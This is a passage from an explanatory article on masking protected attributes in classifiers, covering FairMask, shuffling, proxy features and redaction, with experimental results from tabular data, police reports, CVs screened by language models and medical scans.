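Entering everyone as female achieves a perfect SPD by refusing everybody. A constant can also do the reverse. With a threshold of 0.35, entering everyone as male approves all 200 applicants. The table below gives the difference between men's and women's approval rates in percentage points:

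| Threshold | True value | Everyone male | Everyone female | Predicted value | Shuffled value (on average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.45 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.55 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 20 |

At a threshold of 0.45, replacement changes no decisions. When the bank uses true values, it still scores every man 0.2 higher than a woman with the same hours, but nobody is close enough to the threshold for this to change a decision. A test at only this threshold would find no effect of sex on the bank's decisions. At 0.55, the same score produces a gap of 80 points. The change in SPD after replacement is therefore a poor measure of how much weight a classifier gives to sex unless one also knows how many people score near the threshold.

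A linear score ranks applicants in the same order whichever constant the bank enters, so the choice of constant doesn't affect decisions if the bank adjusts its threshold to match. For example, entering "male" for everyone with a threshold of 0.55 gives the same decisions as entering "female" for everyone with a threshold of 0.35. The bank risks changing its decisions if it changes the constant but keeps the old threshold.

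With non-linear models, the choice of replacement value can also change the gap in scores. Suppose the classifier had learned to add 0.3 for a woman's long hours and 0.5 for a man's. Entering everyone as female would leave a gap of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, while entering everyone as male would leave 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The bank would have to decide whether to score everyone's long hours as it scores a woman's or a man's.

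Hospitals that dropped the race term from the kidney formula faced a similar choice. Dropping it lowers Black patients' estimated kidney function by about 14%, according to *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US*. An estimate below 60 is one of the signs of chronic kidney disease, so a Black patient whose estimate was 65 would now fall below that threshold, at about 56. Applying the race term to everyone would have removed the difference between groups just as completely, but it would have raised other patients' estimates instead, moving some of them above 60.

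### Combinations the classifier never saw

The bank's training data in this example includes men and women with both long and short hours, so changing an applicant's sex always produces a kind of applicant that the data already contains. Real records have many more columns, and one of them may contain "husband" or "wife". Entering everyone as male then creates male wives, and shuffling creates both male wives and female husbands. If the training data contains no such people, it provides no evidence about how to score them. A random forest will still return a score, but the score may depend on which of the two contradictory columns each tree uses.

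Researchers have studied this problem mainly when measuring how much a model relies on a feature, which they often do by shuffling the feature and seeing how much worse the predictions get. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) examines what happens when the shuffled feature correlates with another. In one experiment, the training data lies close to a diagonal line, but the shuffled points fill the whole square around it. Many of these points are therefore far from the training data, where random forests are poor at reproducing the true relationship. As a result, random forests and neural networks make correlated features look more important than they are. Linear models don't have this problem, so the gap formulas above don't capture it.

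Predicted values have an advantage here because an attribute predictor with access to the "wife" column will almost always enter "woman", which keeps the edited record plausible. FairMask's published results on Adult can't show how much this helps, because Peng and colleagues removed all categories without a natural order from that dataset in the final version of their paper.

One can also make shuffling more realistic by restricting how far the shuffled data can depart from the original distribution. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) does this and reports that its measures then identify the important features much more reliably. For the bank, the simplest equivalent would be to shuffle sex separately among applicants with long hours and applicants with short hours. Two-thirds of the long-hours group are men, compared with a quarter of the short-hours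 group, so an applicant's expected score would be 0.633 with long hours and 0.25 with short hours, the same as in the attribute-blind model. The average gap would rise from 0.12 back to 0.153. Synthetic values that fit an applicant's other features preserve the correlation between those features and sex, which makes the values plausible but also restores part of the direct effect.

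## How much do group gaps shrink in experiments?

How much replacing a sensitive attribute shrinks a group gap depends on the data and the classifier. Peng and colleagues measured FairMask's effect on seven public datasets, and several later studies tested it with other classifiers.

### The original experiment

The seven datasets cover income, reoffending, credit, bank marketing, heart disease and medical care, and range in size from 297 to 48,842 people. Two of them, Adult and Compas (which covers criminal defendants), record both sex and race as protected attributes, so there are nine dataset-attribute pairs. For each pair, Peng and colleagues trained a random forest on a random 80% of the records and tested it on the other 20%. They repeated this 20 times and reported medians.

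The table gives the size of each gap in percentage points. "Ordinary" is the random forest without correction, and "shuffled" is the naive baseline. The last row is the average of the nine rows above it.

| Dataset and attribute | SPD, ordinary | SPD, shuffled | SPD, FairMask | EOD, ordinary | EOD, shuffled | EOD, FairMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 18 | 11 | 10 | 24 | 4 | 6 |
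| Adult, race | 9 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Compas, sex | 14 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Compas, race | 14 | 14 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| German credit, sex | 11 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Bank marketing, age | 26 | 10 | 11 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Heart disease, age | 32 | 24 | 24 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Taiwanese credit, sex | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Medical care, race | 4 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean | 14.4 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 9.4 | 4.8 | 4.6 |

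FairMask reduced SPD in eight of the nine pairings of dataset and attribute, and EOD in all nine. Its best-known result is for sex in Adult, where SPD fell from 18 to 10 points and EOD from 24 to 6, while accuracy stayed at 83%. SPD fell most for age in bank marketing, from 26 to 11 points, but only from 14 to 13 for race in Compas. Accuracy never changed by more than two points.

On average, FairMask halved EOD but removed only a third of SPD. Part of this difference comes from how the metrics are defined. A perfectly accurate classifier would have an EOD of zero, but its SPD would equal the actual difference between the groups' outcomes in the data.

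The results look weaker against the four-fifths rule, although it doesn't strictly apply outside hiring. In the published figures, which are rounded, the same four pairings had a DI of at least 0.8 with the ordinary forest and with FairMask. Bank marketing came close with FairMask, rising from 0.45 to 0.78. For sex in Adult, the DI rose from 0.22 to 0.54, so the forest with FairMask still predicted a high income for women only about half as often as for men.

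Small differences in the table don't mean much for the smaller datasets. The heart disease test set has about 60 people. If the two age groups are the same size, changing one person's prediction moves SPD by more than three points, and EOD is based on even fewer people.

### What the attribute predictor adds

Shuffling did almost as well as FairMask, achieving on average about nine-tenths of its reduction in SPD and slightly more than nine-tenths of its reduction in EOD. For sex in the Adult dataset, shuffling gave an SPD of 11 and an EOD of 4, compared with 10 and 6 for FairMask.

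Shuffling also did well against established fairness methods. Peng and colleagues ranked all the methods on every pairing, counting differences that weren't statistically significant as ties. On SPD, FairMask had the best mean rank (1.3), followed by shuffling (1.6) and the three established methods (1.9 to 2.1). So most of the fairness gain in this experiment doesn't seem to require an attribute predictor.

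The predictor's clearest benefit is in recall, which is the true positive rate for everyone together. For sex in Adult, shuffling lowered it and FairMask raised it. Precision, the share of favourable predictions that are correct, went the other way: 72% with the ordinary forest, 75% with shuffling and 67% with FairMask. Together, recall and precision show roughly what would happen to 1,000 people, 240 of whom have high incomes:

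| Method | Predicted to have a high income | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 177 | 127 | 50 |
| Shuffled | 154 | 115 | 39 |
| FairMask | 201 | 134 | 67 |

FairMask makes 47 more favourable predictions than shuffling does, of which 19 are correct and 28 are wrong, so the two methods can differ greatly in recall and still have the same accuracy of 83%. Whether the extra favourable predictions are worth having depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In lending, for example, this means weighing the bank's losses from defaults against the harm to good borrowers who are refused.

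A classifier that makes few favourable predictions can't have a large SPD. When Peng and colleagues ran FairMask on Adult with naive Bayes, SPD for sex was only 6 points, but the classifier found just 30% of the people with high incomes. Its DI was 0.53, almost the same as the random forest's. Measured by DI, FairMask does have a small advantage over shuffling on Adult, at 0.54 against 0.48.

In the other eight pairings, FairMask's recall was at most two points higher than shuffling's. Outside Adult, the strongest evidence for the predictor is Compas with sex as the sensitive attribute, where FairMask lowered SPD to 8 and shuffling lowered it only to 11.

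Peng and colleagues also don't specify whether their baseline, which "randomly shuffles the protected attributes", does this in the training data, the test data or both. Shuffling only the test data would leave the forest and its flip rate unchanged. Yet the flip rate for sex in Adult fell from 20% to 7%, which suggests that they may have retrained the forest on a shuffled column. In that case, the forest had almost nothing to learn from the column, and the baseline is close to an attribute-blind model. The lower recall would then come from losing the information in the sex column during training, not from random refusals at test time.

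The results table doesn't include a model retrained without the attribute. Deleting the column is the simplest alternative to FairMask, but Peng and colleagues don't test their objections to it on their own datasets. If the shuffled baseline is in effect a model that doesn't use the attribute, deleting the column would probably have narrowed the gaps about as much as FairMask did, with somewhat lower recall on Adult. Otherwise, the experiment doesn't show how deleting the column compares with FairMask.

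In *FairPipes*, Molinier, Temple and Perrouin (2024) changed only the test data. They trained seven types of model on the Adult, Compas and German credit datasets, then shuffled a protected attribute or set it to a single value and measured accuracy and group gaps again. The results changed most for perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, and hardly at all for support vector machines, which separate the two outcomes with a boundary. Replacing the values in an attribute's column has little effect on a model whose predictions barely depend on that column.

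### The Adult result in later studies

The large improvement for sex in Adult hasn't held up well in later tests. *Whence Is A Model Fair?*, the 2025 paper with the same lead author, tests FairMask on six of the seven datasets with two other classifiers, logistic regression and gradient boosting (which builds small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones). The paper uses 70% of the records for training and 30% for testing, again with 20 repeats. In 2026, Li and colleagues tested FairMask on three datasets with three repeats and averaged the results over four classifiers (logistic regression, a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network).

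The table shows SPD in percentage points before and after FairMask:

| Study and classifier | Adult, sex | Adult, race | Compas, sex | Compas, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, random forest | 18 → 10 | 9 → 7 | 14 → 8 | 14 → 13 |
| *Whence Is A Model Fair?*, logistic regression | 19 → 18 | 11 → 9 | 33 → 12 | 20 → 15 |
| *Whence Is A Model Fair?*, gradient boosting | 17 → 17 | 8 → 8 | 17 → 14 | 18 → 14 |
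| Li and colleagues, mean of four | 18.1 → 17.6 | 9.8 → 9.2 | 28.4 → 14.2 | 28.7 → 19.2 |

For sex in Adult, FairMask changed SPD by at most one point in all three later results, from a starting gap almost the same as in the original experiment. For Compas, the later results are often better than the original. With logistic regression, SPD for sex fell by 21 points, the largest drop in either study by FairMask's lead author.

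The sex gap in Compas falls from 33 points to 12 with logistic regression and from 17 to 14 with gradient boosting. Logistic regression gives sex the same weight for every defendant. Accuracy on this dataset is only about two-thirds, so many defendants probably have scores near the threshold, where even a modest weight on sex can change the prediction. Boosted trees can use sex for some defendants and ignore it for others, which may be why their gap was smaller at the start.

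Average SPD over the eight pairings covered in both studies by FairMask's lead author follows the same pattern. FairMask reduced this average from 16.0 to 10.5 points with the random forest, from 20.1 to 12.5 with logistic regression, and from 14.6 to 12.5 with gradient boosting.

These averages are only a rough comparison, because the two studies may have used different data under the same dataset name. Both papers list 45,211 customers for bank marketing, but the published accuracy, precision and recall imply that about half of the customers in the original study's test data took up the bank's offer, compared with one in eight in the later study. The ordinary SPD for age was 26 points in the original study and 11 in the later one.

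### Could marital status explain the difference?

The categories Peng and colleagues removed from Adult would include the marital status and household relationship columns, with values such as "husband" and "wife". *Whence Is A Model Fair?* follows preprocessing guidelines from the AI Fairness 360 toolkit but doesn't list the remaining columns, and Li and colleagues don't list theirs either.

If the later studies kept these columns, the attribute predictor could guess sex almost perfectly. J in the formula for a linear score would then be close to 1, and FairMask would change very little, as these studies found.

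The missing columns might also have widened the original gap. The ordinary forest in the original experiment had an EOD of 24 points for sex in Adult, compared with 9.6 to 12 points for the ordinary classifiers in the later studies. A forest without data on marital status may use sex as a stand-in if men in the data are more often married and married people tend to earn more. FairMask would then have been correcting a reliance on sex that removing other columns had partly created.

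The results for race fit this explanation. No value in Adult gives away race the way "husband" gives away sex, so race should be harder to guess. With logistic regression, FairMask reduced EOD for race from 13 to 6 points, but for sex only from 12 to 10. Both results come from the same study and the same type of classifier, so different splits or models can't explain the contrast.

This is only a possible explanation, because the original experiment and the 2025 study used different classifiers, and the choice of classifier clearly matters on Compas. The later classifiers may have used other columns instead of sex, leaving little direct effect for any replacement rule to remove. None of these studies compares the predicted value with a constant, which would help distinguish the two explanations. If a constant narrowed the gap much more than the predicted value did, the predictor must have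 been restoring the effect of sex. If the constant also did little, the classifier had hardly been using the sex column.

Other methods did narrow the gap for sex in Adult in the 2025 study. Exponentiated gradient reduction, which retrains the classifier with a limit on a chosen fairness gap, cut SPD from 19 to 12 points with logistic regression. FaX-AI, which limits the influence of features that may act as proxies, cut it to 13. Accuracy was 84% in both cases, the same as for the ordinary classifier and FairMask. At least part of the gap that FairMask left could therefore be removed without a measurable loss of accuracy.

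Similarly, Li and colleagues found that the eight methods they compared, including FairMask, had an average SPD of 10.8 points for sex in Adult, well below FairMask's 17.6. One of them, MAAT, combines the predictions of separate models trained for accuracy and for fairness. Its SPD was 10.2 points and its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 84.9% for FairMask. FairMask was more competitive on the Taiwanese credit data, where it reduced SPD for sex from 2.1 to 1.1 points, but the gap was already very small. For age in the same dataset, SPD fell from 5.3 to 5.2 points.

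The same study also applied FairMask to training records, written out as text, before fine-tuning two small language models on them. With GPT-4o-mini, this reduced SPD from 16.8 to 13.3 points for sex in Adult and from 43.2 to 20.9 for race in Compas. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, hardly fell in the Compas test. With Qwen2.5-7B, SPD for race in Compas fell from 22.9 to 10.6, but the F1 score fell from 59.1% to 54.4%.

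These results provide little evidence about replacement at test time, because the models were trained on synthetic values, which is closer to training an attribute-blind model.

### Two attributes at once

Most of these experiments mask one attribute and measure the gap for that attribute. When Peng and colleagues masked sex and race together, the results were close to those for masking each alone. On Adult, SPD fell from 18 to 11 points for sex and from 9 to 6 for race. On Compas, it fell from 14 to 9 for sex but again only from 14 to 13 for race.

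Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, ran a harder test by measuring the largest gap between any two subgroups, such as non-white women and white men. If the rates of favourable predictions for four subgroups were 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%, the SPD would be 30 points. They compared 11 methods on five datasets with four classifiers and three fairness metrics, giving 60 scenarios for each method.

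FairMask narrowed the largest gap in 56 of these 60 scenarios (93.3%), and the improvement was statistically significant and large in 41. Averaged over datasets and classifiers, SPD fell by 3.4 points (a 22% relative reduction), AOD by 5.0 (35%) and EOD by 6.7 (32%). Accuracy fell by 0.3 points. Only MAAT narrowed the gap in more scenarios (59).

This is the best evidence that FairMask usually helps, because it comes from researchers who didn't develop the method and covers several types of classifier. It doesn't settle the question about Adult, though, because Chen and colleagues used a version of that dataset with only seven features, half as many as the original, and averaged its results with those from the other four datasets.

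Chen and colleagues' study also casts doubt on FairMask's accuracy advantage over reweighing in the original experiment. Reweighing, an older method, weights training records so that group and outcome are no longer associated in the training data. In Peng and colleagues' results, it lowered accuracy from 83% to 75% for sex in Adult and from 82% to 42% on the Taiwanese credit data. Chen and colleagues, who also used both datasets, found that reweighing reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.1 points. It narrowed the largest gap in 90% of scenarios and reduced SPD by an average of 20% in relative terms, about as much as FairMask did. The large accuracy loss in the first study therefore probably came from how Peng and colleagues implemented or configured reweighing.

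Chen and colleagues also checked whether FairMask's gain in fairness justified its loss in performance, by comparing it with a baseline that replaces a growing share of a classifier's predictions with the most common one. This eventually makes any classifier fair, because everyone gets the same prediction, but it also makes the classifier useless. A worthwhile method should lose less performance than the baseline for the same gain in fairness. FairMask improved fairness and beat the baseline in 80.6% of cases, where each case is one run scored on one combination of fairness and performance metrics. It improved both fairness and performance in 34.0% of cases and made both worse in 6.4%.

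Masking only one attribute is riskier. When Chen and colleagues applied FairMask to a single attribute, the gap for the other one widened in half of the scenarios, and in 18.3% the increase was statistically significant and large. Some methods did much worse. Fair-SMOTE, for example, widened the other gap in 88.3% of scenarios. FairMask may have this effect because the model that guesses the masked attribute still uses the unmasked one. If a bank masks only sex, the model can use race to guess it, and race then affects the loan decision both directly and through the guessed value.

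## Why do the other features keep bias in place?

Replacing a protected attribute changes one column, but other columns usually carry information about the attribute too. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), an early theoretical paper on fair classification, calls this redundant encoding and describes it as a successful attack on "fairness through blindness", also called fairness through unawareness. In redlining, for example, lenders deny services to whole neighbourhoods because most residents are people of colour or poor, which they can do without recording anyone's race.

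A neighbourhood can be a strong proxy by itself. Redundant encoding is harder to notice when it consists of many weak correlates. Suppose the bank's loan form contains a series of yes-or-no questions, and 60% of men and 40% of women answer yes to each one. If half of the applicants are women, each answer has a correlation of only 0.2 with sex. Guessing "man" for every yes is right 60% of the time. But if the answers are independent of each other among men and among women, going by the majority of an applicant's answers works much better:

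| Number of questions | Correct guesses of sex |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 9 | 73% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

Each yes multiplies the odds that the applicant is a man by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each no divides them by 1.5. An applicant with seven yeses and two noes therefore has odds of 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 to 1, or an 88% chance of being a man. Real features overlap, so each extra column adds less information than in this table. A bank that checked its columns one at a time and removed any with a correlation above 0.3 would still keep all 101 questions.

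Deleting a protected attribute often achieves little, and the usual explanation is redundant encoding, meaning that other features carry the same information. *Fairway* (2020) describes an experiment that deleted protected attributes from the training and test data of five datasets, including Adult and Compas, and found almost no change in bias metrics. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) reports the same for deleting gender from Adult, where neither the disparate impact ratio nor accuracy changed much. It concludes that the classifiers reconstructed gender from the other variables.

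That may be right, but the result doesn't prove it, because a classifier that relied on education and never used the gender column would produce the same gap with or without that column. A first step towards telling these explanations apart is to measure how well the remaining columns predict gender.

### Measuring how much the other features reveal

The standard method is to train an attribute predictor on the other features, as FairMask does, and test it on people who weren't in its training data. Researchers often report the result as an AUC, or "area under the ROC curve". For sex, the AUC is the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen man a higher score for being a man than it gives a randomly chosen woman, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect predictor has an AUC of 1.

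For example, suppose again that 80% of the bank's male applicants and 40% of its female applicants work long hours. If we pick a man and a woman at random, the probability that he works long hours and she works short hours is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The probability that they work the same hours is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. AUC counts these ties as half, so a predictor of sex that uses only hours has an AUC of 0.48 + 0.44/2 = 0.70.

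AUC has an advantage over accuracy when the groups differ in size, because a predictor that labels everyone a man has an AUC of 0.5 however many men there are.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports AUCs for seven datasets and tests when strong proxies lead to unequal treatment. The classifiers didn't receive the protected attribute. The researchers changed some or all of the disadvantaged group's favourable training labels to unfavourable ones. This imitates label bias, as when a bank has recorded good female borrowers as bad ones. They then tested the classifiers on unaltered records.

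The table gives the AUC for the protected attribute, followed by the gap in true positive rates between the two groups in percentage points:

| Dataset and attribute | AUC | Gap, original labels | Gap, 20% changed | Gap, all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 1 | 9 | 48 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.989 | 36 | 43 | 63 |
| Community crime rates, ethnicity | 0.985 | 33 | 39 | 67 |
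| Adult, sex | 0.935 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| Skin photographs, skin type | 0.895 | 9 | 16 | 28 |
| German credit, age | 0.794 | 7 | 10 | 25 |
| Compas, race | 0.694 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| US employment, race | 0.682 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

A high AUC means only that discrimination is possible, as the first column of gaps shows. A model can tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray almost perfectly, yet with the original labels the classifier missed disease about equally often in men and women. In Compas, race is much harder to predict, but the gap was 17 points. Training leads a classifier to use information about a group only if it helps fit the labels.

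Biased labels provide such a reason. Changing all the favourable labels of the disadvantaged group raised the gap to at least 48 points in the four cases with an AUC above 0.9. The gap hardly changed in Compas and the employment data, which had the weakest proxies. A classifier can reproduce a bias against women only to the extent that it can tell which applicants are women. Otherwise, the biased labels harm men too. In the employment data, they also lowered the true positive rate of the advantaged group, which kept the gap small.

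The researchers also removed the features most correlated with the protected attribute, one at a time. As the AUC fell, biased labels had less effect on the gap. Removing just the most correlated feature greatly reduced unfairness for marital status in Adult, but made little difference in the employment data.

This suggests that a bank should worry most about strong proxies when it has reason to distrust its labels. The bank may not detect the problem in its own tests, because it has no unaltered records to test on.

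A low AUC doesn't prove safety either. In the earlier example of a box that 3% of women and no men tick, the AUC is only 0.515, but a classifier could still refuse every woman who ticks it. The AUC also depends on the attribute predictor, since a simple model may miss a pattern that a more flexible classifier can use.

### Which proxies are a problem?

A bank may have good reason to use a feature that reveals an applicant's sex. Three entries on a loan application show the difference:

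- **First name.** A name has no bearing on repayment. It can improve a prediction only by revealing something else about the applicant, such as sex.
- **Existing debts.** Debts affect an applicant's ability to repay. If women in the bank's records have larger debts on average, debts also carry information about sex, but the bank would want to know about them even if all its applicants were women.
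- **Salary.** Salary affects repayment too, but discrimination may have affected salary. *Active Fairness Instead of Unawareness* (2020) gives the example of women whose pay was systematically lower than that of their male colleagues. Deleting gender from the data doesn't correct those salaries.

Salary is the hardest case. An underpaid woman has less money for repayments, so a bank that ignored her salary might lend her more than she can afford. But if the bank refuses her because of her salary, she suffers a second time from the same discrimination. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov et al., 2019) connects this kind of harm with "compounding injustice", an idea from political philosophy. On this view, people have a general moral duty not to harm someone through decisions that are based on an earlier injustice against that person and add to it.

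Data alone doesn't show which of these categories a feature belongs to. Two women may both earn $40,000, one because she chose to work part-time and the other because her employer underpaid her. Underpaid women may also have borrowed more, and if so, their debts reflect discrimination too. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* notes a similar limit in its own measures, which may not be able to distinguish biased data from data that accurately records a difference between groups.

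Replacement treats all three features alike. Suppose the bank's classifier uses this linear score:

score = a + b₁ · name + b₂ · debts + b₃ · salary + c · sex

Say the average man scores 0.28 higher than the average woman. Names contribute 0.04 of this gap, debts 0.06, salary 0.08 and the sex entry itself 0.10. Entering the same sex for everyone removes the last part and leaves a gap of 0.18. Someone who accepts debts as a fair reason, but not names or salaries that reflect underpayment, would want a gap of 0.06. Replacement can't remove the name and salary parts because it leaves b₁, b₂ and b₃ unchanged. The bank would also have to alter the other features or their weights.

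Deleting the sex column before training can lead the classifier to put extra weight on first names. Replacing the column with a constant at test time avoids this. But many training methods spread weight across columns that carry similar information, so the classifier may put some weight on names even when it is trained with the sex column.

FairMask also lets names influence predictions through the synthetic value it substitutes for sex. Its attribute predictor selects features by how well they predict sex, so the first name, which is the hardest feature to justify using in a loan decision, is likely to influence that value most. The earlier name-based predictor restored 96% of the direct effect, so using it here would give a gap of 0.18 + 0.096 = 0.276, almost the original 0.28.

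### Biographies and police reports

In a table, the protected attribute at least has its own column. In written material, signs of it may appear anywhere.

De-Arteaga and colleagues collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They removed the first sentence of each biography, which named the person's occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. In one version, they also deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs".

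With names and pronouns present, the simplest classifier correctly identified 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those it correctly identified, so a recruiter using it would see a smaller share of women than the profession contains. In other occupations too, whichever gender was in the minority tended to have the lower true positive rate.

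Deleting names and pronouns narrowed these gaps and left accuracy roughly the same, but some occupations still had large gaps. For the simplest classifier, the correlation between an occupation's share of women and its gender gap fell only from 0.85 to 0.74. To check what information remained, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained models to predict gender from the edited biographies. They used equal numbers of men and women from each occupation so that the models couldn't predict gender from occupation alone. The models were right 65.5% and 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

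Some of the remaining clues were obvious, such as "husband", "mother" and "women". A neural network trained to predict occupations relied more on the word "women" when names and pronouns were missing. De-Arteaga and colleagues considered it infeasible to delete every word correlated with gender because there were so many. Some of these words may also be relevant to the task, since men and women may specialise in different areas of the same occupation.

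De-Arteaga and colleagues also ran unedited biographies through the neural network they had trained on edited ones. The network weighted "she" heavily, even though the word never appeared in that training data. It represented words with numbers learned earlier from a huge collection of web text, and these numbers already linked "she" to related words. An organisation that deletes pronouns from its training data therefore also needs to delete them from new cases.

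These classifiers are old, but researchers have found similar gaps in large language models. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) reports that when different first names were inserted into the same biographies, the model was more often right about the occupation if the name fitted the occupation's gender stereotype. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 had an overall gap of only 6 points in true positive rate, but a typical gap of about 28 points within individual occupations. Neither result shows how much bias would remain without names and pronouns.

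Police reports pose a similar problem when prosecutors decide whether to charge a suspect. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that hides mentions of race, hair and eye colour, people's names and locations. It also hides officers' names, because a prosecutor might remember where an officer usually works. A district attorney's office in a large American county used the program for incoming felony cases. Prosecutors recorded a first decision based on the redacted report, then saw the full file and had to explain any change to that decision in writing.

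An expert who read the redacted reports could still guess, with an AUC of 0.70, whether a case involved a Black person. A model that used only the alleged offences reached 0.63. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues argue that their redaction is close to the practical limit, because prosecutors have to know what a suspect is accused of. Like the debts on a loan application, the alleged offence is relevant to the decision but also correlates with race.

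This test measured what a human reader could infer, which is appropriate when a human makes the decision. It would be less reassuring if a classifier processed the reports, because a model trained on thousands of them might detect clues that the expert missed.

The redaction hardly changed charging rates. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues had also found little evidence of racial bias in the office's earlier decisions, so the redaction may have had little to correct. California has since required prosecutors to introduce race-blind charging. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2024) registered a randomised trial under the same title to test whether the method reduces bias or has unintended effects.

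### Anonymised CVs

Employers can now ask a language model to compare or score CVs, often after removing applicants' names. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested what happens when other personal details remain. They wrote one CV without such details for each of 100 job advertisements in Singapore, then made 40 variants of each CV by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups. Qualifications stayed the same, and no CV included a name.

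The language models they tested could identify gender and ethnicity from these details with F1 scores above 0.9. Languages were enough to identify ethnicity. Gender required a combination of clues, as these results for Gemini 3 Flash show:

| Details included in the CV | F1 score for gender |
|---|---|
| None | 0.472 |
| Languages | 0.474 |
| Languages and activities | 0.774 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.861 |
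| Languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies | 0.980 |

Tan and colleagues then had 18 models judge the CVs. In one test, each model compared a CV containing personal details with the same CV without them. A model that ignored the details would give every group a win rate of 50%. On average, the win rates of the most and least favoured groups differed by 6.5 percentage points. Chinese men most often ranked first, and the Indian groups ranked lowest.

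In a second test, the models scored each CV separately. CVs with details typical of men ranked above CVs with details typical of women in all four ethnic groups. Asking the models to explain their decisions didn't reliably reduce the disparities.

Some of the details might matter to an employer. For example, membership of a robotics club may suggest technical skill. So Tan and colleagues ran another test in which the CVs differed only in the languages listed. The Chinese version won most often with all four models, although none of the advertisements asked for a particular language. This doesn't completely settle the matter, because an employer in a country where three-quarters of people are Chinese might still value a Chinese language.

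The size of the effect in real hiring is also unclear. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical details, and human volunteers who saw all of them identified gender and ethnicity almost perfectly. Many real CVs probably contain fewer or subtler clues.

The language model that writes a CV can also add clues of its own. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, gave several small language models 30 anonymous job-seeker profiles and 40 names, and had each model write a German CV for every combination. They then removed the names and converted gendered job titles to a common form. Finally, they trained a simple classifier to work out from the remaining words whether the original name had been male or female:

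| Model that wrote the CVs | AUC for gender | AUC for ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.900 | 0.499 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.915 | 0.540 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.754 | 0.503 |

Every name was paired with the same profiles, so the clues to gender couldn't have come from the applicants' qualifications. The strongest clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral German word for a skilled worker, which GPT-4o mini used more often in CVs for women. It used the gendered words *Fachmann* or *Fachfrau* more often in CVs for men. Leininger and colleagues had merged those two words into one neutral form, but whether a CV used that form or *Fachkraft* still indicated the applicant's gender.

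A screening system has no good reason to prefer one of these words, but it could learn to if past employers favoured men. Leininger and colleagues call such leakage a prerequisite for bias, not evidence of discrimination. As a precaution, they suggest that applicants leave out their names when asking a language model to write a CV.

Removing names can eliminate nearly all of a model's gender bias when little else in a CV signals gender. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models with 60 Japanese CVs and 12 pairs of names. The models favoured women, and removing the name eliminated nearly all of this effect, whereas an instruction to ignore gender made no meaningful difference. But the experiment varied the names on otherwise matched CVs, so it can't show how a model would respond to other signals of gender, such as hobbies or word choice.

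Other features may also matter more as models become less sensitive to names. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) reports that the more recent of its 12 models had less explicit gender and race bias but still showed bias related to applicants' education. Removing names wouldn't address this bias. Education can reflect earlier disadvantage, but it can also be relevant to a job, so removing it might discard useful information.

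### Photographs and medical scans

Images usually have no separate entry for sex or race that one could replace, so the obvious alternative is to cover the person's face or body. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that this leaves many clues to gender in two large collections of photographs, from an image's average colour to the position of the people in it. Models could still predict gender better than chance when the researchers hid people's appearance.

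Race is even harder to mask in medical scans, because people can't see which features reveal it. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Factors that might have explained these results, such as body mass index (AUC 0.55) and breast density (0.61), predicted race much less well. The networks also didn't depend on any single part of the body or level of image detail, so there was no obvious area to mask.

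This means that removing race from a patient's record wouldn't prevent a model from using race. As with sex in the chest X-rays above, it doesn't show that a diagnostic model treats groups differently.

Developers can also train a model to discard information about the protected attribute, instead of covering part of an image. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models* (2024) reports that, among methods that change how a model is trained, one of this kind had the lowest accuracy on every dataset. It also warns that hiding race in photographs of faces may remove information about skin colour. That could be a serious loss in a model meant to recognise skin disease.

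### Masking words inside a language model

Some recent methods mask only part of a prompt's influence. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, describe one that works with an existing language model and needs no retraining. Language models write text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculate a score for every possible next token. COFT changes these scores as follows:

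1. It makes a copy of the prompt in which neutral placeholders replace sensitive words, such as "he" or "Latino".
2. The language model calculates scores for the next token from both prompts.
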